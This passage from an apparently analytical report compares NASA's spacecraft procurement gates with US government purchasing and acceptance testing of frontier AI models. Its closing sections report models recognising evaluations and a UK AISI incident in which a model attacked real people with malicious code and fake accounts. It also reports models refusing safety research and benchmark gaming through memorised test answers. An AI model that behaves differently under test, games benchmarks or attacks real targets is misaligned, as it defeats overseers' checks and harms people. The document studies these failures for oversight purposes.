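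### Four agreements of up to $200 million

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed with OpenAI in June 2025 and with the other three companies in July. In its announcement, CDAO (2025) said it wanted to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little human direction.

*Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Department of War's list of that day's awards, gives each July agreement a value of $200 million, but the department set aside only $1,999,998 for each company at signing. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the four agreements would reach $800 million only if the department exercised all its options. By 31 March 2026, the amount set aside for OpenAI had risen by one dollar, according to *HQ08832590012*, the entry for its agreement in HigherGov's contract database. The department had meanwhile extended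 the work by a year, to June 2027. Public databases may leave out money for classified work, so OpenAI may have received more.

The department therefore initially committed 1% of the possible total, whereas NASA's first milestone payment to SpaceX was 8% of the original agreement. A buyer that commits so little can leave at little cost. But an option is a weaker check than a milestone payment, because the buyer can exercise it without evidence that the product works.

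Fixed-amount prototype agreements typically list milestones and a payment for each, but the award notices don't include any milestones or milestone payments. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages from the four agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes no success criteria, but the department heavily redacted many of the pages, and the redactions may cover such criteria.

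The pages do show that the department was paying the companies to build prototypes for uses from logistics to military intelligence. The companies would also brief officials on how their models performed, teach seminars, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of future models. A company can complete a briefing or a seminar without showing that its model is reliable. SpaceX's first COTS milestone was also only a briefing, but later milestones in its agreement required tests and flights.

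Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She said in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of the maker's claims. Developers probably know the most about their next models, so their forecasts are useful, but a buyer that relies only on those forecasts has no check on the supplier.

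One released document does contain a requirement for how a model should behave. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom turn down requests. OpenAI and the department say this was a draft, and that OpenAI rejected the wording before signing. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Either way, the department at least proposed the wording. A military buyer has good reason to want a model that doesn't refuse lawful orders, but a low refusal rate measures how useful the model is to the buyer, and a supplier could achieve it by removing safeguards.

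### From prototype to production without a new competition

NASA had to run a separate competition before it could buy deliveries from the companies it had funded under COTS. But under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the Defense Department may award a production contract without a new competition if it chose the company for the prototype through competition and the company "successfully completed" the project.

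The law defines a prototype broadly enough to include a pilot of commercial technology or a demonstration that something is useful in operations, so adapting an existing chatbot for military staff can count. A production contract puts the results of the prototype into continued or expanded use.

This is the closest existing counterpart to the step from COTS to CRS, and on paper it is stricter because it requires proof before purchase, the order that NASA first planned and then abandoned. But the law does not define successful completion. The department decides whether a project has succeeded, and the criteria in the agreement can be precise or vague.

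In the department's procurement rules, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts* requires the official awarding an ordinary production contract to have "sufficient documentation" that the company met both conditions. The original solicitation and agreement must also have provided for a follow-on contract, although the statute no longer requires this of the solicitation. The rule does not specify what evidence of success the documentation must contain.

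Larger sums require approval from more senior officials.

| Expected cost, including options | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Prototype, over $100m and up to $500m | A written finding that this kind of agreement is essential to the project's success |
| Prototype, over $500m | A written finding that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and 30 days' notice to Congress's defence committees |
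| Follow-on production, over $100m | The same national security finding, and notice to the committees when the department uses the authority |

Each of the four AI agreements falls in the first row if the department exercises all its options. In these findings, senior officials must explain why the department needs the special procedure, but none of the findings covers whether the product is safe or reliable.

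The law also requires less private money than NASA did. A project can qualify if the company or other non-federal sources pay at least a third of its cost, or if a "nontraditional" defence contractor plays a significant part. According to HigherGov, OpenAI's agreement uses the second route and lists no non-government funding. The lack of private money matters less here than it did for rockets, because OpenAI had already built its models, while Rocketplane Kistler could not finish its vehicle without investors.

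A larger weakness of the gate between prototype and production is that a software buyer may not need to pass through it. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and the department amended their prototype agreement to let the military use OpenAI's models across its classified networks. The department had published no finding that the prototype was a success. NASA could not have expanded its cargo service this way, because each delivery needed another rocket. A model that works on one network can be copied to another, so a prototype can reach many users before anyone signs a production contract.

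### What a model needs to run on classified networks

Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use and turned to other suppliers.

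On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with six companies in addition to Google, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). The six were SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined later, bringing the total to eight. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that staff would use the products through GenAI.mil, an internal portal that more than 1.3 million of them had adopted. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by September the department was about to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

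The department's announcement, which Campfyre reposted, said the companies would deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact levels rank computing environments by how sensitive their information is, and Levels 6 and 7 are for classified information. Level 5 allows sensitive but unclassified information, and its safeguards include encryption and an activity log for auditors, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training. In December 2025, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil at that level.

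Authorisation at one of these levels means that an official has accepted the security of the environment in which the model runs, including who can read the data and whether an intruder could get in. Even in a perfectly secure environment, a model could invent a fact in an intelligence summary or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document. The department may test for such failures separately, but users cannot infer from an impact level that it has.

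The nearest parallel in the NASA case is the rules for visiting the space station, since both decide whether an outside company's product may connect to a government facility. But NASA's rules also covered how the product behaved. Before Cygnus could come close to the station, it had to show that it could hold its position and retreat. A comparable rule for an AI model might require it to stop when an operator tells it to, and to stay within the files and tools it has permission to use.

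Most of the published limits in the classified agreements apply to the buyer, the Department of War, which may put the models to "lawful operational use". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a term that prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring "U.S. persons or nationals", and the company says it also prohibits use for autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force* reports that legal experts doubt how much these commitments mean without explicit exceptions in the contract. Even if the commitments hold, they do not require OpenAI to prove anything about how its model behaves.

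OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which could contain such a requirement, but the department redacted all of it. The Google and xAI documents that The Intercept received have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' classified agreements.

### Civilian purchasing and the price of nothing

Civilian agencies increasingly buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole government. Its September 2026 agreement with OpenAI removes the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves usage charges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). GSA says agencies will have discounted pricing for more than two years.

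This is a good deal for agencies, but it weakens payment as a gate. An agency that pays no licence fee can withhold only the discounted usage charges, and losing those is unlikely to worry a company with many private customers. The agency can put more pressure on the company by no longer using the model.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the current purchasing rules in an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) groups the memorandum's provisions by stage of purchase. Before awarding a contract, agencies should bring in technical, legal and security experts and consider contracts that describe the result they want. The contract should cover government data, intellectual property and the risk of dependence on one vendor. After the award, an official must authorise the system before anyone deploys it, and the agency should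 keep monitoring its performance.

OMB encourages agencies to test a product before they buy it and throughout its use. For independent evaluations, it says they should use data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles what the system will handle in practice. This advice is sound because a developer that has the test questions can train its model on them. The Defense Department's 2025 agreements, however, allow the department to share its benchmark datasets with the companies. Sharing them may produce a better model, but the department would then need other data to evaluate it.

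OMB encourages agencies to test models and allows them to set strict requirements, but it does not specify a score that a model must reach. Each agency has to decide what counts as passing and work out most of the other details.

### GSA's right to test and suspend

GSA went further with a standard AI clause for its contracts, effective 19 October 2026. The agency issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

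The clause allows the government to run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and anything else it chooses. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor must report material changes within seven calendar days if they increase bias, weaken safety guardrails, or make the model less capable or less truthful.

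The right to suspend is the closest thing in these contracts to NASA's power to hold a capsule away from the station. GSA strengthened this right during drafting by removing the June version's limit, which allowed a suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". Agencies also have the right to run assessments, but they don't have to use it, and the clause sets no pass mark.

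The seven-day notice also leaves gaps. A developer could weaken a guardrail and not report it for a week, while agencies kept using the changed model. When SpaceX changed Dragon's software during its first approach to the station, NASA knew at once and had to approve the next attempt. The list of changes that must be reported covers a model that gets worse, but it does not clearly cover one that becomes much better at finding security flaws while its guardrails stay the same. For a frontier model, that could be the change an agency most needs to know about.

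The clause applies when the government buys AI, including AI features in document and productivity software. It does not normally cover AI that a contractor uses internally, unless the government receives or can access the tool. So a contractor could use an untested model to help write a report for an agency without the clause applying.

### What industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections from Palantir and Nvidia. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, said it could not answer for models it did not control. Nvidia said the draft would burden publishers of open models, who may have no relationship with the government and never see its data.

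The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, added that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force a developer to disclose its intermediate steps. Palantir also argued that GSA had no authority to issue such a rule and should withdraw it. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA.

GSA kept the clause but changed a good deal of it.

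| Subject | Objection or earlier draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | Companies called "unbiased AI principles" vague | Contractors make "reasonable efforts" towards factual accuracy and objectivity |
| Subcontractors | Duties depended on a company's role | Duties pass down only to those that handle government data |
| Open models | Publishers could not comply | Fully open models escape the foreign-control requirements, but models that publish only their weights do not |
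| Main contractor | Palantir objected to answering for other companies' models | Still responsible, and must use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |

GSA also capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system, after a termination for cause, at 25% of the affected order.

Keeping the main contractor responsible gives the agency one company to hold to account when a model fails. If the reseller has no responsibility and the developer has no contract with the government, neither owes the agency an explanation. Palantir is right that a reseller cannot repair another company's model, but the reseller can demand evidence from the developer before offering it. NASA similarly held Orbital responsible for an engine that another company had refurbished.

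### GAO's study of 13 acquisitions

Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO studied how the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and GSA managed 13 AI acquisitions. Its auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements, the latest from February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. They chose the acquisitions for variety, so the results do not represent all federal AI purchases. Only some of the 13 involved generative AI, and others used older techniques such as facial matching.

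Officials at all four agencies and the Commerce Department reported the same six kinds of problems. They lacked technical experts, found ordinary purchasing too slow, and had trouble securing data rights, writing requirements, testing products and predicting costs.

The problems often made one another worse. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), officials buying a tool to help draft disaster plans used an existing contract because a new one would have missed their deadlines. The terms of that contract prevented them from requiring the vendor to test the tool after the award. Officials at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract could take two years, and by then the technology they were buying was no longer new.

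Testing was difficult even for agencies that wanted to do it. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist because AI services are too varied and complex. GSA was running its own tests on leading models, partly to find out whether new versions were worth their higher prices.

Prices could also be high. The Army rejected one proposal for AI targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

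GAO's main criticism was that agencies did not record what they learned. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. A staged purchase should allow an agency to stop before full use, as the department did. But officials kept no record of the lessons while the department was buying several other tools for suicide prevention. FEMA officials also failed to document that a damage-assessment model confused different types of housing, and the agency renewed the service for a year. All four agencies agreed to start collecting such lessons.

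### Maven as a staged purchase

The study's clearest example of a staged purchase is Maven, a military system that searches satellite and aerial images for possible targets, which people then assess. Maven officials gave relatively small contracts to several AI vendors and tried their products before committing to larger purchases. NASA also used more than one supplier, but each Maven contract put less money at risk.

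Maven also shows the problem with dividing money into stages without specifying what each stage must achieve. To get new capabilities quickly, the Defense Department first funded it without well-defined requirements. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables because the contracts did not define them. They have since added measures of model performance for the follow-on contracts.

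GAO does not report how many vendors failed the trials or how much the trials cost, so it is hard to say how well they screened vendors. Maven's task is also unusually easy to score, because an analyst can check whether a model found the vehicle in an image, while a general-purpose model may have to do thousands of different tasks.

### NASA's gates and their nearest AI counterparts

| NASA's gate | Nearest counterpart for frontier AI | Main difference |
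|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment after a result meets written criteria | The Defense Department's fixed-amount prototype agreements | No published success criteria |
| Proof that the company has raised private money | None in the OpenAI agreement | The law allows an alternative to sharing the cost |
| Demonstration before routine deliveries | Trials before purchase, as in Maven | OMB encourages testing but sets no pass mark |
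| Large follow-on purchase, originally planned to come after a demonstration | Production contract after a successful prototype | Needs no new competition, and the department judges success |
| Separate authority to start each mission | Official authorisation before a system's deployment | Covers a system, which may then have many uses |
| Safety and interface rules for approaching the station | Security authorisation for government networks | Protects information and does not establish how the model behaves |
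| Power to stop an approach | GSA's right to suspend use | Available at any time, but only under contracts with the clause |
| At least 20% of the price withheld until Orbital delivered | None published | Free licences leave less money to withhold |
| Certification before regular crew flights | None | No official body certifies a frontier model for a stated use |
| FAA launch licence | Voluntary government access before release, under Executive Order 14409 | Developers do not need a licence |

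## Writing acceptance tests for a general-purpose model

NASA could weigh the cargo that a capsule brought to the station. Its interface document for visiting spacecraft could be exact because every capsule did the same few things. An agency buying a frontier model has no comparable way to measure whether the model is safe and useful for the many tasks it wants done, including some that its staff have not thought of yet.

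A product must pass an acceptance test before the buyer accepts it and pays. To write one for a general-purpose model, the agency has to choose some measurable part of what it wants. The developer then has a reason to favour that part over the rest.

### Paying for what the contract can describe

Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves out things that matter to the two sides. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses private prisons as its main case. A government can specify some features of a prison in advance, but it cannot foresee every way a contractor might save money running it. If the contractor hires fewer or cheaper guards, the prison may become less safe even though the contractor has kept to the contract.

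In their model, the contractor puts effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers the value of the service by b(e), all in dollars. The contractor keeps the saving and does not bear the loss of quality, so it keeps cutting until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar, where c′(e) = 1. The government would want it to stop earlier, where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

An AI supplier could make a similar saving by giving the model less computing time for each answer, which might worsen only its answers to difficult questions. Hart and colleagues assume that the government is the only customer. Frontier models also have private customers, who would probably object to a general decline but are unlikely to notice if the model gets worse at applying the rules for disability payments.

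Tying payment to a test can worsen performance on whatever the test leaves out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect creative thinking and drill the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus when important parts of a job are hard to measure and compete with the rest for the worker's attention. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to the state tests in 1989 to improve her rating. A developer can do much the same by training a model on benchmark questions.

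Their analysis suggests that an employer can separate work it can measure from work it cannot, and restrict what people do where it cannot reward them for doing the right thing. An agency could likewise pay by results only for narrow uses that it can test well. For everything else, it could pay a flat price and limit which files and tools the model can access.

### Predicting performance in the agency's own work

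A test is valid for a purpose if its scores predict what the buyer wants to know. Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, often predict poorly how a model will perform on an agency's own work. Lee compares models on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. An agency that wanted a programming tool and chose by the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

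A test can measure the right skill but use unrepresentative examples. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they expected their damage-assessment model to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training data.

The best available acceptance test is a private set of tasks drawn from the agency's own work, as the White House budget office advises. But building one takes expertise that agencies often lack. Officials buying a tool to help assess veterans' benefits claims told GAO that they had struggled even to set criteria for choosing a supplier.

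NIST now offers to run such tests. NIST (2026), a July road map, describes its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which lets an outside organisation supply a private dataset and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them without releasing the data and publishes the scores. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests, including some on sensitive government data. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three, and *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one example model. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

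| Task | Trials | Measure | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a chart shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that traps electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Check whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average of the false-alarm and miss rates | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Say whether three video frames show a public safety emergency | 3,000 | Weighted sum of the false-alarm and miss rates | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

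Tossing a coin would score about 0.50 on the genetics test, so the model did worse than chance. It made far fewer errors that mattered on the video test, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The model is open and dates from autumn 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about today's frontier models. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, and say NIST does not endorse any product it tests. An agency would still have to decide what score was good enough.

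AITE is still too small to help most agencies. NIST will accept only a few more tests in the first phase, and will choose them partly by how easy they are to add. Developers don't have to take part, though an agency could make a test on its own data a condition of a contract.

### Measuring danger

A valid score on a misuse test has to predict how much a model would help someone do harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that each test specify a harmful outcome, the person attempting it and the tools that person already has. The test should then identify which obstacle the model removes and measure how much faster, easier or more reliable the attempt becomes.

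The DualChem benchmark does part of this for chemistry. Scale AI built it with CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), and Scale keeps the questions private.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on topics from molecular design to purification. Chemists wrote them so that each answer could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose. Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50% correct, and the best scored about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% alone and 48% with AI help.

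That 16-point gain is good evidence that models help people answer such questions. It is weaker evidence that they would help someone make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

A contract also can't simply require a higher or lower score, because a government laboratory wants its chemistry assistant to be accurate, but that same accuracy worries security officials. The contract therefore needs a separate rule on when the model should refuse. Sehwag found that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. But a model that refused all 600 questions would be useless to honest chemists, so somebody has to decide how many of their requests it may refuse. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that such policy decisions belong to the government.

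### Tests that wear out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A 50% milestone in a contract signed in July 2025 would have looked ambitious at the time but trivial 14 months later.

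SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in open-source software for models to repair, lost its value for other reasons. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and advised against using it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that problems and answers had got into models' training data. OpenAI also examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected working repairs, so at least 16% of the whole set, or about 82 tasks, was faulty. A contract that demanded a score of 95% could have favoured a model that had memorised the expected answers over one that wrote good repairs.

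Leaked answers ruin a test for almost any purpose, but an easy test can still be useful to a buyer. A benefits office, for example, only needs questions that an unsuitable assistant would fail, even if the best models answer them all correctly. High scores are a bigger problem in tests for dangerous abilities, because a model that answers every question correctly may be able to do much more than the test measures.

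An agency can write new questions for each stage of a purchase and keep them sealed until the supplier submits its model, but it need not discard all the old ones. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) estimated statistically how well each question separates stronger models from weaker ones. It found that many biology tasks no longer separate them but that a harder group still does. Keeping some unpublished questions from one stage to the next would also let the agency compare results between stages.

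Researchers can still write tests that frontier models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AIs on 68 mathematics problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%. Mathematics suits such tests because a computer can check a proof even if no person has found one before. For most government work, people have to write the questions and mark the answers, and both cost money at every stage.

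### How hard the testers try

A capable model can also score low because the tester uses it badly. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and much of it depends on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and passes its actions back. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the foundation running this set of abstract puzzles recorded 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a different connection to the same model.

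The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt, a test with one attempt will usually find nothing. But someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20).

A developer will complain if a weak harness lowers its model's score on a test of usefulness, but it has no reason to do so on a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score helps it. The model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested.

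The contract should therefore state how much effort the testers must make. Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model the same published harness and a budget of $300 per problem, or at most $20,400 per model. A test for dangerous abilities would also need to specify the tools, the number of attempts, and the testers' time and expertise, and to require a harness at least as good as the developer's own. Testing an office assistant is simpler because the agency can use the setup its staff will have. A stronger setup would overstate the performance they will get.

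Even with a generous budget, testers cannot establish the most a model could do, because someone may find a better method after the test. Careful testers would report that they did not get the model to perform the task within a stated budget, and would leave open whether others could.

### What exactly has passed

An acceptance test covers a particular combination of parts: the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its standing instructions, the documents and tools it can use, and the safeguards that filter requests and answers. Changing any of these can change the result. For example, a new search tool could bring outdated rules into an assistant's answers even if the weights stayed the same.

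Brundage and colleagues say that, for this reason, an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Major releases and serious incidents would prompt new reviews, and automated monitoring would track smaller changes between reviews.

A contract can do this by listing the tested version of every part and saying which changes require another test. GSA's seven-day notice rule is weaker because it does not require another test. The agency would also need a way to detect unreported changes. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the agency could ask it the same private questions every week and investigate when the answers change.

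Freezing a version could prevent the supplier from quickly fixing a dangerous fault, such as a security hole. The contract could let the supplier make urgent repairs immediately if it reports them the same day, the agency runs a short test within a week, and the supplier can restore the old version.

### A test for a benefits-office assistant

Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that US defence and homeland security officials write acceptable failure rates into the success criteria of prototype agreements, though it does not propose a rate. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also wants agencies to decide what results they expect before testing and to start real-world trials where little is at stake.

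Suppose a benefits office wants an assistant to "answer questions accurately and helpfully". A supplier could claim that almost any product meets this requirement, and the office could just as easily deny it.

The office first needs to state what it will use the assistant for. The assistant will draft replies to claimants' questions about eligibility, amounts and deadlines, but it will not decide claims. A caseworker will check each draft before sending it.

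Next, the office defines a serious error as one that could cause a claimant to lose money, miss a deadline or receive money they would have to repay. Clumsy wording does not count. Two experienced caseworkers mark each draft separately, and a third settles their disagreements.

For the task sample, the office draws 2,000 questions at random from the past year's enquiries, with at most one per claimant. It removes personal details and never shows the questions to the supplier.

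The error limit is 2%. The office should choose this figure by first marking its own staff's replies. If staff make serious errors in 3% of replies, a 2% limit is sensible.

The confidence level is 95%, meaning that an assistant with a true error rate of 2% should have no more than a 5% chance of passing. If the test has n questions and allows k errors, an assistant with a true error rate of p passes with probability

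P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With no errors allowed, this is the same (1 − p)^n as for a clean record of rocket flights. The office sets k as high as it can while keeping the probability at or below 5% when p is 2%.

| Questions | Serious errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 2% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.5% |
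|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 4% | 98% | Over 99% |

All three tests protect the office about equally well, but the smallest is unfair to a good supplier. An assistant with half the permitted error rate would fail it 78% of the time, but would fail a 2,000-question test only 2% of the time. If two caseworkers each marked all 2,000 drafts, at ten minutes a draft, the marking would take about 670 hours in total. That is a modest amount of work for an assistant that thousands of staff will use, but a large amount for a small office.

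The vague requirement has become a payment condition. The listed version of the assistant must make no more than 29 serious errors on 2,000 questions that the supplier has not seen.

An average can hide a bad result for a small group. If only 60 of the questions concern appeals, the assistant could get 29 of those wrong and still pass. The office could add a separate sample of 299 questions on appeals and emergency payments and allow no serious errors. Passing would support a limit of 1% on the rate of serious errors for such questions.

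The calculation also applies only to ordinary questions like those in the sample, not to the questions someone would ask to steal a claimant's records. To test for such attacks, the office could give three skilled testers two weeks to try to make the assistant reveal another person's file, and reject the assistant if they succeed even once.

A supplier whose assistant fails may correct it and try again on new questions, but the contract should limit the number of attempts. An assistant with a true error rate of 2% has a 4% chance of passing a single test, but almost a 20% chance of passing at least one of five. The rule for retesting an assistant after it passes could be as follows:

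| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model's weights | Repeats every test with new questions |
| The supplier changes instructions, documents or safeguards | Marks 300 new questions, and repeats every test if it finds more than five serious errors |
| The assistant gains a tool or access to more records | Repeats the security test before turning on the new access |
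| Benefit rules change | Tests new questions on the changed rules before they take effect |
| Nothing changes | Marks 200 recent drafts every three months |

The office would need a different test before letting the same model decide claims. An agency with hundreds of uses for a model could not spend 670 hours on each, so it would have to reserve tests of this size for uses where a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

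### Safety cases for what the test leaves out

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil already use them. For an AI system, a safety case can combine test results with facts about the staff and the workplace that no test of the model would cover.

The benefits office might want fewer than 0.5% of the replies that reach claimants to contain a serious error. The test supports an error rate below 2% in the drafts. If caseworkers catch at least 80% of those errors, fewer than 0.4% of replies will still contain one, which meets the target. But the 80% is an assumption until someone tests it, for example by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the caseworkers find.

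The safety case would also state that caseworkers have time to read every draft. If the office later doubled their workload, the argument would no longer hold, even though the software had not changed.

The supplier would write the case, with help from the office on the office's own procedures. That puts the burden of proof on the supplier, whereas some people who worked on Starliner felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe. But a persuasive case can still be wrong, so the office should pay someone independent of the supplier to look for flaws in it before accepting the assistant.

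## What a passed test says about hidden failures

The benefits office can test its assistant because a caseworker can recognize a wrong deadline. Other faults are harder to catch. A model might behave well during a test and badly afterwards, or fail so rarely that no practical test would reveal it. To know how reassuring a pass is, a buyer has to estimate how often an unsafe model would also pass.

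### How much a pass lowers the risk

Bayes' rule turns that estimate into a probability. If U means that a model is unsafe and S that it is safe, the chance that a model is unsafe after it has passed is

P(U | pass) = P(U) × P(pass | U) / [P(U) × P(pass | U) + P(S) × P(pass | S)].

Suppose an agency thinks before testing that a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that 95% of safe models would pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe and 855 of those pass. If 10 of the 100 unsafe models also pass, a model that passed has a 10 in 865 chance of being unsafe, or about 1.2%. If 90 of them pass, the chance is 90 in 945, or about 9.5%, which is barely below the agency's original estimate of 10%.

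| Share of unsafe models that pass | Chance a model is unsafe after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row safe and unsafe models pass equally often, so neither result should change anyone's mind.

The 10% starting figure is only an illustration, and reasonable people would disagree about it. Testers can partly measure the pass rate of unsafe models by training some models to have a known fault and counting how many pass the test. The measured rate will probably be too low, because planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

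Repeating a test helps only if the second result is independent of the first. If a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, passing two independent tests that each let through 10% of unsafe models would cut that chance to about 0.1%. But if an unsafe model passes the first test because it recognises that it is being tested, it will probably pass the second for the same reason.

### Models that recognise a test

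Unlike a rocket, a frontier model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness may change how it behaves. Suppose half of all unsafe models would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, as safe models do, while the other half would pass only 10% of the time. Unsafe models would then pass 52.5% of the time, and the chance that a model that passed is unsafe would be 5.8% instead of 1.2%.

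More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. Testers had four frontier models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, where the models had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The testers confirmed no sabotage, and none of the models could reliably tell the simulated work from records of real use. But two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, could distinguish tests from real use when prompted, so a model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one. Both models also often refused to do the safety research, which left the testers with less behaviour to judge.

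The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an accident during a hacking exercise in July 2026. It had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people instead. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

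AISI's researchers then replayed the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often.

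Testers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Mythos 5's written reasoning suggests that it behaved worse because it mistook the real world for a test. Believing that it is being tested can therefore make a model behave better or worse. The reasoning may also be an excuse, since the model attacked even when it could say who would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could explain away almost any failed test.

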